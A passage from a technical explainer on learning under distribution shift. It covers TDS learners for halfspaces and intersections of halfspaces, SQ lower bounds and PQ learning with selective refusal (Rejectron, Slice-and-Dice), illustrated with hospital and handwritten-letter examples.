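If the labels are free of noise, a simpler method needs far fewer test records. It comes from *active learning*, in which a learner chooses which records to have labeled. The learner can skip any record to which all the remaining candidate rules assign the same label.

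Fix an accuracy ε′. The *disagreement region* of h is the set of all points x for which two rules f₁ and f₂ in the class satisfy

- P_train[f₁ ≠ h] ≤ ε′ and P_train[f₂ ≠ h] ≤ ε′;
- f₁(x) ≠ f₂(x).

The doubtful patients in the earlier two-dimensional example, within 1° of the learned line, formed such a region. Klivans and colleagues' learner has three steps:

1. Train h on A's records until its training error is at most ε′.
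2. Reject if more than a fraction ε/2 of B's records lie in the disagreement region.
3. Otherwise, accept and return h.

The true rule is within ε′ of h. Outside the region, every rule that close gives the same label as h, so h is correct there. All of h's errors on B's sample therefore lie in the region, which contains at most ε/2 of the records. The other ε/2 allows for sampling error.

For completeness, the region must contain few of A's patients. Active learning researchers measure this with the *disagreement coefficient*, which is essentially the largest ratio of the region's probability to ε′. For homogeneous halfspaces and Gaussian data, it grows like √d. It is about 25 for d = 100, which is why each wedge in the earlier example held 1% of patients and the wedges together held 25%.

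To shrink the region to 5% of A's patients, h must be within about 0.36° of the true rule, a training error of 0.2%. The weighted wedge test reaches a limit of 5% at 1.8°, a training error of 1%. The region method therefore requires more precise training, but it needs only about d/ε + 1/ε² test records, up to constants and logarithms. For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, this is 1,100, compared with 10 billion.

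Checking whether a patient x is in the region is easy. If every candidate direction is within distance β of w, the candidates can disagree about x only when |w · x| ≤ β‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the patient's distance from the origin.

### When training shows only one label

The region method fails for general halfspaces. Suppose d = 100 and the true rule is + when w* · x ≥ 10. As in the earlier example with threshold √d, no realistic sample from A would contain a +, so A's records give practically no information about the direction w*.

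Suppose the learner returns a halfspace with the right threshold, 10, but an arbitrary direction. Its training error is almost zero, as is that of every other halfspace with threshold 10. But for any patient at distance 10 or more from the origin, the halfspace pointing directly at the patient gives the label +, while another gives -. The disagreement region therefore includes all such patients, who make up about 48% of Gaussian patients in 100 dimensions.

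The learner would therefore reject even when B's patients are distributed exactly like A's, which violates completeness. A smaller ε′ helps only if it is exponentially small in d, and training then needs exponentially many records.

Homogeneous halfspaces avoid this problem because each label always covers half of a Gaussian population.

### Two cases

Klivans and colleagues repair the method by checking whether the rarer label's share of A's records is above or below 1/T, where T is a fixed power of 1/ε.

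**Both labels are common enough.** The learner can then recover the halfspace very precisely. It codes the labels as y = +1 and y = −1 and averages y·x over A's records. In every direction perpendicular to w*, the label is independent of the measurement, so the average tends to zero. Along w* it tends to

2φ(τ), where φ is the standard Gaussian density and τ is the threshold.

The average therefore points in the right direction once there are enough records. With a million records and d = 100, the total noise in the perpendicular directions is about 0.01. For τ = 0, the signal is 0.80 and the direction is off by about 0.7°. For τ = 2, the signal falls to 0.11 and the error rises to about 5°. For τ = 10, the signal is about 10⁻²², which is too small relative to the noise to recover the direction.

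To find the threshold, the learner projects A's records onto the estimated direction, tries each projected value as a cut-off and keeps the one with the fewest training errors. It then considers all halfspaces whose direction and threshold are close to these estimates, and rejects if they give different labels to too many of B's patients. The constants in the proof are not optimized for practical use. The bound on the threshold's error contains the rarer label's share raised to the power −50, so a share of 10% contributes a factor of 10⁵⁰.

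**One label is very rare or absent.** The learner returns a constant classifier, say "always -". This is nearly perfect at A, and it is safe at B unless too many of B's patients lie beyond the unknown hyperplane. The moment bound from the previous section covers every possible direction w:

P_test[w · x ≥ τ] ≤ (average of (w · x)^k over B's records) / τ^k.

The learner does not know τ either, but a rare label implies a large threshold. For a Gaussian, the average of (w · x)^k is (k/e)^(k/2), up to a small constant factor. If τ² is at least k, the bound is at most about e^(−k/2), so a degree of order log(1/ε) is enough to bring it below ε.

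The next table shows this calculation for d = 100, assuming B's moments match Gaussian moments exactly. The third column is the largest share of the rarer label at A for which the check works.

| ε | Degree k | Rarer label's share at A | Moments to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 0.7% | 1.7 billion |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.08% | 47 trillion |
| 0.0001 | 20 | 0.0004% | 3 × 10²² |

If 5% of B's patients lie at 10 along some direction w, they raise the average of (w · x)⁶ to at least 50,000, compared with 15 for a Gaussian. The learner then rejects without needing to find w.

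Together, the two cases give a realizable TDS learner for general halfspaces that runs in time d^(O(log 1/ε)). At ε = 0.01, the exponent is around 10, compared with 10,000 for a running time of d^(1/ε²). The learner still needs a lot of computation, nearly all of it to certify a classifier that gives every example the same label.

### Mass in a hidden direction

In their paper on intersections, Klivans and colleagues show that SQ algorithms essentially cannot avoid the high moments by using a cleverer test. They reduce TDS learning to a detection problem, in which an algorithm must determine whether an unknown distribution is Gaussian or has noticeable mass beyond some hyperplane where a Gaussian has almost none.

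A TDS learner for halfspaces solves this problem as follows:

1. Draw m Gaussian points and label all of them -. Give them to the learner as training data.
2. Use the unknown distribution as the test distribution.
3. If the learner rejects, answer "not Gaussian".
4. If it accepts, estimate how often its classifier outputs + on the unknown distribution. Answer "not Gaussian" if this is more than 4ε of the time, and "Gaussian" otherwise.

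If the unknown distribution is Gaussian, the learner must accept and return a classifier that labels almost all points -. Now suppose that a fraction 10ε of the unknown distribution lies beyond some hyperplane, but a Gaussian point lies beyond it with probability at most 1/(100m). With probability at least 99%, none of the m training points lies beyond the hyperplane, so a halfspace that is + beyond it would also produce the all-minus labels. The learner must therefore reject or return a classifier that is nearly right for this halfspace, which means that it labels at least a fraction 9ε of the distribution +.

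It remains to build distributions for which detection is hard. They are Gaussian in every direction except one, which is chosen at random. Along the hidden direction, the distribution has the same low-degree moments as a Gaussian but more mass far out. A small example shows that this is possible:

| Value along the hidden direction | Probability |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.77% |
| 0.70 | 61.68% |
| −1.24 | 37.55% |

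Up to rounding, the averages of x, x², x³ and x⁴ are 0, 1, 0 and 3, the same as for a standard Gaussian. But a Gaussian value is 4 or more only 0.003% of the time, about 240 times less often than here. No test that uses only moments up to degree 4 can detect this extra mass in the tail.

For the theorem, Klivans and colleagues start with a Gaussian and move a mass of 13ε from just above zero out to ln(1/ε). This barely changes the low-degree moments, because ε is much smaller than the relevant powers of ln(1/ε). They then replace the modified distribution with a finite set of points and use linear programming to adjust the probabilities until the moments match exactly. No point loses more than 10% of its probability, so most of the distant mass remains there.

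An algorithm given the hidden direction could easily detect the difference by projecting the data onto it. Otherwise, any direction it tries is likely to be nearly perpendicular to the hidden one, with a correlation of about 1/√d. If the first k moments match, the first difference in moments along the tried direction is of order (1/√d)^(k+1). For d = 100 and k = 4, this is about 10⁻⁵, and measuring an average that accurately takes about 10 billion records.

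The theorem sets d = ε^(−1/4). It allows the learner to use A's records in any way, up to a number that grows faster than any polynomial in d, but gives it only approximate averages of B's. Such a learner must either make an enormous number of queries or have averages accurate to within

d^(−Ω(log(1/ε) / log log(1/ε))).

This nearly matches the running time d^(O(log 1/ε)), since the exponents differ only by a log log factor. Because ε is d⁻⁴ here, a running time polynomial in d and 1/ε would be polynomial in d alone, which the theorem rules out for SQ algorithms.

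For d = 100, the theorem applies at ε = 10⁻⁸, far smaller than a hospital would ask for, so it does not rule out a much faster method at ε = 0.1. It also covers only SQ algorithms. These include most common techniques, such as gradient descent and moment methods, but not solving linear equations, the method that made parities easy.

### Balanced labels

The hard cases all depend on training data that show only one label. A rule is *η-balanced* if each label has probability at least η under the training distribution. The lower bound does not apply to ε-balanced halfspaces. For these, the learner can recover the direction and threshold from a polynomial number of A's records and check the disagreement region, all in polynomial time.

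A can verify balance by counting its own labels, but it cannot verify that the joint error is small. At ε = 0.1, a treatment that works for 30% of patients easily meets the balance condition, but a screening test for a disease that affects one patient in 10,000 does not, and B may well be a referral centre where that disease is common. For intersections of two general halfspaces, the lower bound holds even when the labels are balanced.

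## How are intersections of halfspaces certified?

Suppose a treatment works only for patients who meet several conditions at once, such as one risk score below a limit and another above it. If each condition is a halfspace, the rule is an *intersection of halfspaces*. It assigns + when

w₁ · x ≥ τ₁, w₂ · x ≥ τ₂, ..., and w_m · x ≥ τ_m

all hold, and - otherwise. The unit vectors w₁, ..., w_m are the *normals* of the intersection. In the plane the + region can be a wedge, a strip or a polygon. In general it is a convex region with at most m flat sides.

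Intersections are the standard next case after a single halfspace, and they are hard to learn even without distribution shift. In their April 2024 paper on intersections, Klivans and colleagues describe learning them in time polynomial in d, m and 1/ε as a notorious open problem, even with Gaussian inputs and noise-free labels. In 2026, Klivans and colleagues note that learning an intersection of just two halfspaces is a long-standing open question when the training distribution is arbitrary.

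Moment matching certifies intersections of m halfspaces in time d^(Õ(m⁶/ε²)). For two halfspaces and ε = 0.1, the exponent is 6,400, ignoring constants. Two papers from 2024 give much faster algorithms, which first use A's labels to locate the rule. Both papers assume Gaussian training inputs and an ε-balanced rule.

### Finding the directions that matter

A record x may have 100 measurements, but its label depends only on the m numbers w₁ · x, ..., w_m · x, where w₁, ..., w_m are the normals of the halfspaces. Once the learner knows which directions are perpendicular to all the normals, it can therefore ignore them.

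The learner uses A's + patients to find a subspace that should nearly contain every normal. The condition w · x ≥ 0 removes half of a Gaussian population, and the variance of w · x among the remaining patients drops from 1 to 0.36. In directions perpendicular to all the normals, the variance stays at 1. The learner therefore takes the subspace spanned by the m mutually perpendicular directions in which the + patients vary least.

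Santosh Vempala proposed this method in 2010 for ordinary learning, with a claimed running time of (m/ε)^(O(m)) times a polynomial in d. Klivans and colleagues found a gap in the proof. Because a finite sample gives only approximate variances, the proof must show that any direction noticeably aligned with a normal has a variance clearly below 1, which the 2010 paper did not do.

The margin can be small, for example when two homogeneous halfspaces have normals 1° apart. Their intersection is a 179° wedge. Within it, the variance is 0.36 along the middle of the wedge but 0.994 in the perpendicular direction in the normals' plane. With 100 measurements per point, a small sample would not distinguish that second direction from the 98 irrelevant ones. Missing it would do little harm here, because both normals lie within half a degree of the wedge's middle, but a proof must also cover intermediate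 angles and more than two halfspaces.

Klivans and colleagues could repair the result in part:

- They prove a margin that is exponentially small in 1/ε², which raises the running time to 2^(poly(m/ε)) times a polynomial in d. They do not know whether a better analysis exists.
- They recover a polynomial cost for this step if the intersection is *non-degenerate*. For two halfspaces, it is enough that the normals either coincide or are well apart.
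- For homogeneous halfspaces, they can instead use an earlier algorithm by Vempala, which finds the subspace in time (dm/ε)^(O(m)).

### Covering the candidates

Once the learner has the subspace, it can search for the intersection. For homogeneous halfspaces, the method has five steps:

1. Lay a grid of candidate directions in the subspace, fine enough that every true normal is close to a candidate.
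2. Apply the strip-and-spread test of the previous section to B's records for each candidate. Reject if any candidate fails.
3. Form every intersection of at most m candidates, and keep those with a training error of at most ε/5.
4. Reject if any two of the remaining intersections disagree on more than a fraction ε/2 of B's records.
5. Otherwise, accept and return any remaining intersection.

One intersection on the list, say g, has normals close to the true ones. Step 2 guarantees that each of its halfspaces rarely disagrees with the matching true halfspace on B's records. Two intersections can differ only where some pair of matching halfspaces differs, so g's error is at most the sum of the m disagreement rates. The grid is fine enough to keep this sum at most ε/4.

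After step 4, the learner does not need to identify which intersection is g, because whichever one it returns disagrees with g on at most ε/2 of B's records and is therefore wrong on at most 3ε/4 of them. The remaining ε/4 allows for sampling error.

If there is no shift, the learner accepts. Any two remaining intersections have low training error, so they disagree on at most about 2ε/5 of A's patients. B's patients have the same distribution, so the same bound holds for them.

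Step 4 computes a discrepancy distance, which is NP-hard to compute over all pairs of halfspaces. A's labels have reduced the class to a finite list, so the learner can compare every pair on it, but the list is still long. For two halfspaces and ε = 0.1, the published limit of 7θ^(2/3) for the strip-and-spread test requires a candidate within 0.0043° of each normal. In a plane, this takes about 42,000 directions, which form 870 million pairs. With five halfspaces, it takes at least 4 × 10¹⁹ directions, which form about 10⁹⁶ intersections.

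B needs relatively few records because the number required grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, B needs dm²/ε² records, which is 40,000 for d = 100, m = 2 and ε = 0.1.

General halfspaces need an extra check because a condition with a very remote threshold excludes almost none of A's patients, so it hardly changes the variance. The variance is 0.987 for the condition w · x ≥ −3, and for w · x ≥ −5 it differs from 1 by less than one part in 100,000. The learner leaves such conditions out of its classifier. To certify that few of B's patients violate any of them, it then matches B's moments up to a degree of order log(m/ε), as for a single halfspace with a rare label. This takes d^(O(log(m/ε))) time and test records.

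### An accurate classifier has nearly the right boundary

In June 2024, Chandrasekaran and colleagues showed how to check a single classifier h instead of searching through candidates. They proved that if h disagrees with a balanced intersection f on a small enough share of patients drawn from a Gaussian distribution, every patient on whom they disagree lies either close to h's boundary or far from the origin.

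To see why, suppose f and h disagree on a patient x who is more than ρ away from h's boundary. Then h gives the whole ball of radius ρ around x one label, but f gives a noticeable share of that ball the same label it gives x, which is the opposite of h's. If x is not too far from the origin, the ball has a noticeable Gaussian probability, so f and h would disagree on more patients than we assumed.

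The argument fails for rules with tiny isolated regions. A + region the size of a pinhead would hardly affect h's error at A, but all of B's patients might lie in it. Convexity and balance exclude this:

- If x is outside the + region, some hyperplane separates x from the region, so at least half of the ball around x is outside too.
- If x is inside, a different argument applies. A balanced convex region contains a ball of a certain minimum size. By convexity, it also contains the cone that joins x to that ball, and the tip of the cone fills part of x's neighbourhood.

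B's test rejects if too many records lie within ρ of any one of h's m hyperplanes. It also rejects if the top eigenvalue of the second-moment matrix is too large, since too many patients might then be far from the origin. Computing the m counts and the eigenvalue takes time polynomial in d, m and 1/ε. The geometric argument concerns individual patients, so it holds for any test distribution.

The counts are simple only because h is itself an intersection of halfspaces, so the distance from a record to each hyperplane is |w · x − τ|. If h came from polynomial regression, it would be the sign of a high-degree polynomial, and B would have no such formula for the distance to its boundary. Chandrasekaran and colleagues therefore train h with a 2018 algorithm by Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart that returns an intersection of halfspaces.

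### Cheap tests need accurate training

The classifier must be extremely accurate for this test to work. Suppose that ρ = 0.05, that f and h depend on the same two measurements, and that f gives at least 10% of each small disc the same label as the disc's centre. B wants to certify that at most 5% of its patients lie more than R from the origin.

| B's check on distant patients | Distance R | Disagreement allowed at A |
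|---|---|---|
| Top eigenvalue at most 1 | 6.3 | about 1 in 4 trillion |
| Moments up to degree 6 match | 3.1 | about 1 in a million |

The eigenvalue check only weakly limits how many patients can be far away, so R must be large, and a disc that far out has a tiny Gaussian probability. Checking higher moments allows a smaller R but requires more work from B. The general theorems have the same trade-off. With the eigenvalue check, testing is fully polynomial, but training takes time exponential in m⁵/ε. With the moment check, training takes (m/ε)^(O(m³)) times a polynomial in d, and testing takes (dm)^(O(log 1/ε)).

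In both versions, A can train once and send h to many hospitals, each of which tests its own records. Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that users of large pretrained models often have far less computing power than those who trained them. But A cannot use held-out records to verify an error rate as low as one in 4 trillion. B therefore has to rely on the training theorem, which assumes that A's inputs are Gaussian and its labels are almost free of noise.

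Label noise is a serious limitation because the bound on the test error contains the joint error λ raised to the power 1/(12m), multiplied by a further factor. For two halfspaces (m = 2), λ^(1/24) alone is below 0.1 only if λ is below 10⁻²⁴. The much slower Chow test tolerates a joint error of order ε.

### Convex sets that depend on few directions

A treatment might work for patients whose two main measurements lie inside an ellipse. This region is convex, but it is not an intersection of finitely many halfspaces. Chandrasekaran and colleagues gave the first efficient TDS learners for balanced convex sets that depend on only m directions, again with noise-free labels.

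Training uses the variance method to find an m-dimensional subspace and fits a polynomial classifier within it. B then projects its records onto the subspace and divides a large box around the origin into small cubes. It rejects if

- too many records fall outside the box;
- any cube contains more than twice its Gaussian share of records;
- the top eigenvalue of the second-moment matrix is too large.

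In the original space, each cube is a cylinder that extends infinitely in the d − m ignored directions. A box from −3 to 3 contains 3,600 cubes of side 0.1 for two directions and 778 million for five.

Suppose first that the subspace is exactly right. The region where h and the true rule disagree consists of whole cubes and cubes cut by a boundary. The whole cubes contain at most twice their Gaussian share of B's patients, and that share is small because h is accurate at A. Each cut cube lies near one of the two boundaries, where a Gaussian puts little probability if the cubes are small.

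The subspace is slightly tilted, so the projection moves each patient a little. This matters only for patients near the true boundary and for distant patients, whom the projection can move further. The cube counts limit the number of patients near the boundary, and the eigenvalue check limits the number of distant ones. The method's complexity is exponential in m, so it is exponential in d when the set depends on all d directions.

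### Running times

The table assumes Gaussian training inputs and noise-free labels. All rows except the first also require balanced labels. The non-degenerate rows treat the degree of non-degeneracy as a constant.

| Class | Method | Running time | Test records |
|---|---|---|---|
| General halfspaces | moment matching | d^(Õ(m⁶/ε²)) | d^(poly(m/ε)) |
| Homogeneous | covering, variance method | poly(d) · 2^(poly(m/ε)) | Õ(dm²/ε²) |
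| Homogeneous | covering, Vempala's earlier algorithm | (dm/ε)^(O(m)) + d(m/ε)^(O(m²)) | Õ(dm²/ε²) |
| Homogeneous, non-degenerate | covering, variance method | poly(d) · (m/ε)^(O(m²)) | Õ(dm²/ε²) |
| General | covering, variance method | d³ · 2^(poly(m/ε)) + d^(O(log(m/ε))) · (m/ε)^(O(m²)) | d^(O(log(m/ε))) |
| General, non-degenerate | covering, variance method | d^(O(log(m/ε))) · (m/ε)^(O(m²)) | d^(O(log(m/ε))) |
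| General | boundary test with eigenvalue | training: poly(d) · 2^(O(m⁵/ε)); testing: poly(d, m, 1/ε) | poly(d, m, 1/ε) |
| General | boundary test with moments | training: poly(d) · (m/ε)^(O(m³)); testing: (dm)^(O(log 1/ε)) | (dm)^(O(log 1/ε)) |
| Convex, m directions | cubes in the subspace | training: poly(d) · 2^(poly(m/ε)); testing: poly(d) · (m/ε)^(O(m)) | poly(d) · (m/ε)^(O(m)) |

### Why two halfspaces are harder than one

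A single homogeneous halfspace has a TDS learner that runs in time polynomial in d and 1/ε. Klivans and colleagues prove that no SQ algorithm achieves this for intersections of two homogeneous halfspaces unless the labels are balanced. As ε shrinks, either the SQ algorithm's running time or the accuracy it needs from its averages must involve ever higher powers of d.

The proof uses a detection problem known to be hard for SQ algorithms, which is deciding whether an unknown distribution is Gaussian or has a noticeable share of its points exactly on some hidden hyperplane through the origin. As in the proof for a single halfspace, the TDS learner receives Gaussian training points, all labelled -, and test points from the unknown distribution.

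The intersection of two halfspaces that face in almost opposite directions is a thin wedge of + points. A wedge of 0.001° contains one Gaussian point in 360,000, and the wedge can be as thin as the proof requires, so the all-minus labels are consistent with it. Such a wedge can still contain half of the hidden hyperplane, and a second wedge can contain the other half. If a 10ε fraction of the unknown distribution's points lie on the hyperplane, at least one wedge contains a 5ε fraction of all points. The learner must then reject or return a classifier that labels at least a 4ε fraction of all points +. On a Gaussian, it must accept and return a classifier that almost never outputs +. The learner's output therefore distinguishes the two cases, which solves the detection problem.

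The balance condition removes this obstacle because the thin wedge contains almost none of A's patients. For any fixed number of balanced homogeneous halfspaces, the covering method runs in time polynomial in d and 1/ε.

Balanced labels are not enough when the halfspaces can have general thresholds. Suppose one halfspace is u · x ≥ 0 for a known direction u, and the other excludes only points beyond a distant hyperplane whose normal direction is unknown. A's labels are then split evenly but give almost no information about the second halfspace.

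The reduction must again distinguish a Gaussian from a distribution with a 10ε fraction of its points beyond the hidden hyperplane. It runs the learner twice, first with training labels sign(u · x) and then with sign(−u · x). If either run rejects, the reduction concludes that the distribution is not Gaussian. If both accept, it adds the fractions of points that the two classifiers label +. For a Gaussian, the total is within 2ε of 1, because the halfspaces defined by u and −u partition the space. For the other distribution, the points beyond the hidden hyperplane should be labeled − in both runs, so the total is at most 1 − 8ε.

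The resulting lower bound is essentially d^(Ω̃(log 1/ε)), the same as for a single unbalanced halfspace. It holds even for non-degenerate intersections where each label covers at least a third of A's patients, so the covering method is nearly optimal for these intersections when m is fixed.

The boundary test is consistent with this bound, even though its total running time is polynomial in d for fixed m and ε. The lower bound sets d = ε^(−1/4) and limits the number of training examples, while the boundary method may train on a number of examples exponential in 1/ε = d⁴, far above that limit. With so many examples, A's data reveal fairly distant hyperplanes, and the eigenvalue check is enough for those still further away.

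### Comparison with ordinary learning

For intersections of m homogeneous halfspaces, certification adds little running time when m is small. The best ordinary learner for noise-free labels takes time (dm/ε)^(O(m)), and the covering method adds d(m/ε)^(O(m²)).

Moment matching takes much longer than ordinary learning when there are many halfspaces. An ordinary learner from 2008 takes time d^(Õ(log m/ε²)), even with arbitrary label noise, while moment matching has m⁶ in its exponent instead of log m. For m = 100, m⁶ is a trillion and log m is about 5.

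The 2026 improvements are to moment-based methods, which are also the methods that handle noisy labels well. For intersections, the sandwiching polynomials of Klivans and colleagues lower the exponent to about m³/ε⁴ when m is large. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cover decision trees in which each node tests which side of a hyperplane the patient lies on. For depth t and size s, their exponent is Õ(t⁴s²/ε²), and the error bound is λ + opt + ε. An intersection of m halfspaces is such a tree, with depth and size about m, because the tree can check the conditions in turn and stop at the first that fails. The exponent is then m⁶/ε² again, so this result does not improve the running time for intersections.

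## Is refusing single test points different from refusing the whole test set?

A PQ learner can decline to make predictions for individual patients, whereas a TDS learner must accept or reject hospital B's whole test set. (P and Q stand for the training and test distributions in the 2020 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues.) This is a big practical difference for B. But in a COLT 2026 paper, Klivans and colleagues proved that the two tasks are equally hard, up to polynomial factors, if the learner has to work for every training distribution.

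### A classifier and a selector

A PQ learner receives A's labelled records and B's unlabelled ones. It returns a classifier h and a *selector* s, a function that outputs "predict" or "refuse" for each patient. Let f be the true rule, in the realizable setting. With probability at least 1 − δ, both of these must hold:

- *accuracy*: P_test[h(x) ≠ f(x) and s(x) = predict] ≤ ε;
- *rejection rate*: P_train[s(x) = refuse] ≤ ε.

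The second condition limits refusals at A, although it is B that needs predictions. No learner could promise few refusals at B, because B's patients may all lie where A has none. Still, a limit at A implies one at B. The refused patients form a set, and no set's probability differs between the hospitals by more than the total variation distance (TV), so

P_test[s(x) = refuse] ≤ P_train[s(x) = refuse] + TV ≤ ε + TV.

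This bound is often loose. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that if no kind of patient is more than Λ times as common at B as at A, the selector refuses at most a fraction Λε of B's patients. For example, suppose B sees only the kinds of patients that make up one third of A's population, in the same relative proportions as at A. Then the TV is 0.67 but Λ is 3, so with ε = 0.01 the selector refuses at most 3% of B's patients.

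The accuracy condition limits errors as a share of all of B's patients, not only those who get a prediction. If the selector refuses 95% of patients and ε = 0.01, up to a fifth of the predictions for the rest may be wrong.

### A mixed test set

Suppose B has 10,000 patients. Some follow A's distribution. The others, called foreign here, lie in the right-hand wedge of the first picture, where the two candidate rules conflict. The table compares the two models for ε = 0.01, ignoring sampling error and the failure probability δ.

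| Foreign patients | TDS learner | PQ learner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | accepts: 10,000 predictions, at most 100 wrong | at least 9,900 predictions, at most 100 wrong |
| 1,000 | rejects: no predictions | at least 8,910 predictions, at most 100 wrong |
| 10,000 | rejects: no predictions | may refuse everyone |

In the second row, the TDS learner has to reject the whole test set, because its predictions could be wrong for half of the 1,000 foreign patients and soundness allows only 100 errors. The PQ learner can refuse to predict for all the foreign patients, plus at most 1% of the 9,000 familiar ones.

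But the refused patients may all belong to one group that A's data left out. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that such uneven refusals can themselves be harmful, and that collecting more varied training data is then better, even if it costs more.

### Refusing where rival rules conflict

The 2020 paper's algorithm, Rejectron, looks for rules that fit A's labels as well as h does but disagree with h about B's patients:

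1. Find a rule h in the class that fits all of A's labels.
2. Among the rules that also fit all of A's labels, find the rule c that disagrees with h on as many of B's unrefused records as possible.
3. If c and h disagree on at most a fraction ε of B's records, stop. Otherwise, refuse every point where they disagree and go back to step 2.

Suppose each patient has one measurement and each rule is an interval, with + inside and - outside. A has 10,000 records, all labelled -, so h can be "always -". Any other rule that fits A's labels must have its + interval entirely inside a gap between neighbouring records of A. Rejectron finds the gap that contains the most records from B. With ε = 0.01 and 10,000 records from B, it refuses to predict in that gap if the gap contains more than 100 of them, then looks for the next most crowded gap.

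When the algorithm stops, no gap contains more than 100 unrefused records. The true + interval lies within a single gap, so h misclassifies at most 100 of the remaining records. Without B's records, the algorithm could not identify the dangerous gaps, and refusing every gap would mean refusing everyone.

At most 99 gaps can contain more than 100 of B's records. Even if these are the widest gaps, a new patient at A falls into one of them about 5.6% of the time. If ε is 0.001, the limit per gap drops to 10 records, and the share of A's patients refused could reach 31%. Reducing errors at B therefore increases refusals at A, unless both hospitals supply more records.

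The general proof is similar. The true rule f fits A's labels, so it is always one of the candidates in step 2. When the algorithm stops, the unrefused records on which h and f disagree therefore make up at most a fraction ε of B's records. Each earlier round refuses more than a fraction ε of B's records, so there are fewer than 1/ε such rounds. The algorithm never refuses any of A's training records, because every c agrees with h on all of them. It therefore refuses few new patients at A, by a VC-dimension argument.

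Step 2 is close to a test of localized discrepancy, since it compares h only with rules that fit A's labels. A TDS learner could reject the whole test set once it found a bad rival, whereas Rejectron refuses only the region where that rival disagrees with h.

For halfspaces with 100 measurements, guaranteeing at most 10% refusals at A and 20% errors at B takes about 1.2 million records from each hospital under the paper's bound. The bound on these rates shrinks roughly as √(v/n), where n is the number of records and v is the VC dimension, so halving it takes about four times as many records. Ordinary noise-free learning has the faster rate v/n, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that PQ learning cannot achieve that rate for every class. In return, a version of the guarantee holds even against an adversary who sees h and all of A's data before choosing B's records.

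### The oracle

To carry out step 2, Rejectron needs an *empirical risk minimization (ERM) oracle*, a subroutine that finds the rule with the fewest mistakes on any labelled dataset. The algorithm gives the oracle an artificial dataset with two parts:

- n + 1 copies of each of A's n records, with the label that h gives it;
- one copy of each unrefused record of B, with the opposite of the label that h gives it.

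A rule that disagrees with h on even one of A's records makes n + 1 mistakes, more than it could avoid on all of B's records. The oracle therefore returns a rule that agrees with h on all of A's records and disagrees with it on as many of B's as possible.

Even when the original labels are noise-free, usually no rule fits this artificial dataset perfectly, so the oracle must solve an agnostic learning problem, which is NP-hard for halfspaces. Klivans and colleagues point out that Rejectron needs the oracle even when the training distribution is as simple as a Gaussian.

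### Handwritten letters

Goldwasser and colleagues tried a simplified method on images of handwritten letters. They trained classifiers on 56,000 lower-case images of the letters a, d, e, h, l, n, r and t, then built two test sets of 48,000 images each. Half of each set was new lower-case images from the same source. The rest of the first set was capitals. The rest of the second came from a simulated spammer, who took one misclassified image of each letter and made 3,000 copies, each with a tiny change to one pixel.

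The method was a one-round version of URejectron, a variant of Rejectron that uses no labels. URejectron looks for any two rules that agree on the training inputs but disagree on many test inputs, much as the ordinary discrepancy distance does. This lets it work with any classifier, but it may refuse more points than necessary. The researchers trained a model to tell training images from test images, then refused the images that looked most like test images. They did this with a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and again with a neural network. The random forest and neural network that classified letters had error rates of 3.6% and 1.3%, respectively, on ordinary lower-case images.

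The paper's curves show that, on both test sets, a suitable threshold gave few refusals on training letters and few errors on the accepted test images. For comparison, the researchers ran SelectiveNet, a neural network that uses only training data to learn when to refuse.

| Images | Refused by SelectiveNet | Reported error |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-case letters | 21.08% | 0.02% |
| Half capitals | 45.89% | 0.81% |
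| Half spammer's copies | 24.04% | 76.78% |

The 76.78% can't be a share of the accepted images in the mixed set. Even if SelectiveNet had accepted and misclassified all the spammer's copies, they would make up only 66% of the images it accepted. SelectiveNet does have a weakness, though, because its refusal rule doesn't use the test set and so can't account for one image appearing 3,000 times. It did well on the capitals, so in this experiment the unlabelled test data were essential only against the spammer.

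The experiment shows that a simple heuristic can work on two rather easy shifts, but it did not test the version of the algorithm that has a proof.

### Mistakes on one side only

*Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) replaces the ERM oracle with a weaker one, a *reliable learner*, and proves that no oracle weaker than a reliable learner is enough. A reliable learner learns from a single source of data with arbitrary label noise and must almost entirely avoid one kind of mistake.

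A false positive is a - example that the classifier labels +, and a false negative is the reverse. Let opt₊ be the smallest false negative rate among rules in the class that have no false positives. A positive reliable learner must return a classifier with

- a false positive rate of at most ε;
- a false negative rate of at most opt₊ + ε.

Suppose + means that a patient can safely go home. The classifier must almost never send an unsafe patient home, and it must send home nearly as many safe patients as the best rule that never makes that mistake. A negative reliable learner has the same guarantee with the signs swapped, and a class is reliably learnable if it has both kinds of learner. Ordinary agnostic learning is harder, because the learner must compete with every rule in the class, including those that make both kinds of mistake.

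PQ learning has a similar asymmetry. The selector must refuse few of A's patients but may refuse any number of B's, so a useful distinguisher is one that almost never mistakes a patient of A's for one of B's. Kalai and Kanade's algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, uses reliable learners to find such distinguishers:

1. Train h on A's records, then separate the points that h labels + from those it labels -.
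2. For the - part, build a dataset that is half A's patients, with their true labels, and half B's patients, all labelled +.
3. Run a positive reliable learner on this dataset, and refuse the region that its classifier labels +. The region contains few of A's patients because the classifier has few false positives.
4. Repeat with B's remaining patients until fewer than a fraction ε of B's patients remain in this part, or the new region contains fewer than a fraction ε/2 of those remaining.
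5. Treat the + part in the same way, with the signs swapped.

The true rule f has no false positives on the artificial dataset, because A's patients carry f's labels and B's are all +. In the - part, f labels + the patients that h gets wrong. If many of B's remaining patients are among them, the reliable learner finds another region to refuse, because it must do nearly as well as f. Once it no longer finds one, h must label nearly all the remaining patients correctly. Each part takes at most (2/ε) ln(1/ε) rounds, which is 46 for ε = 0.1.

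A four-point example shows why the algorithm must handle the points that h labels + and the points it labels − separately. Let the class be homogeneous halfspaces in the plane. Suppose A's patients lie only at two opposite points, u and −u, while B's lie at u, −u, v and −v. A's labels do not determine the label of v, so a learner should refuse v and −v but keep u and −u. No line through the origin separates one pair from the other. But h labels only one point from each pair +, and a line can separate those two points.

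For the converse, Kalai and Kanade turn a PQ learner into a positive reliable learner. Given noisy labelled data, they use the - examples as training data and the + examples as unlabelled test data. They run the PQ learner and output + where it predicts + or refuses, and - otherwise.

Let c* be the rule that attains opt₊. It has no false positives, so it labels every training example - and could be the true rule. The PQ learner must therefore be accurate for c* on the test data. Whenever the final classifier outputs - for a + example, either c* does too, which accounts for opt₊, or the PQ learner has made one of its few errors. A false positive requires the PQ learner to refuse a training point or mislabel it, and both are rare. (The definition of PQ learning does not limit errors on training points, but mixing some of them into the test data does.)

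### From single refusals to a verdict

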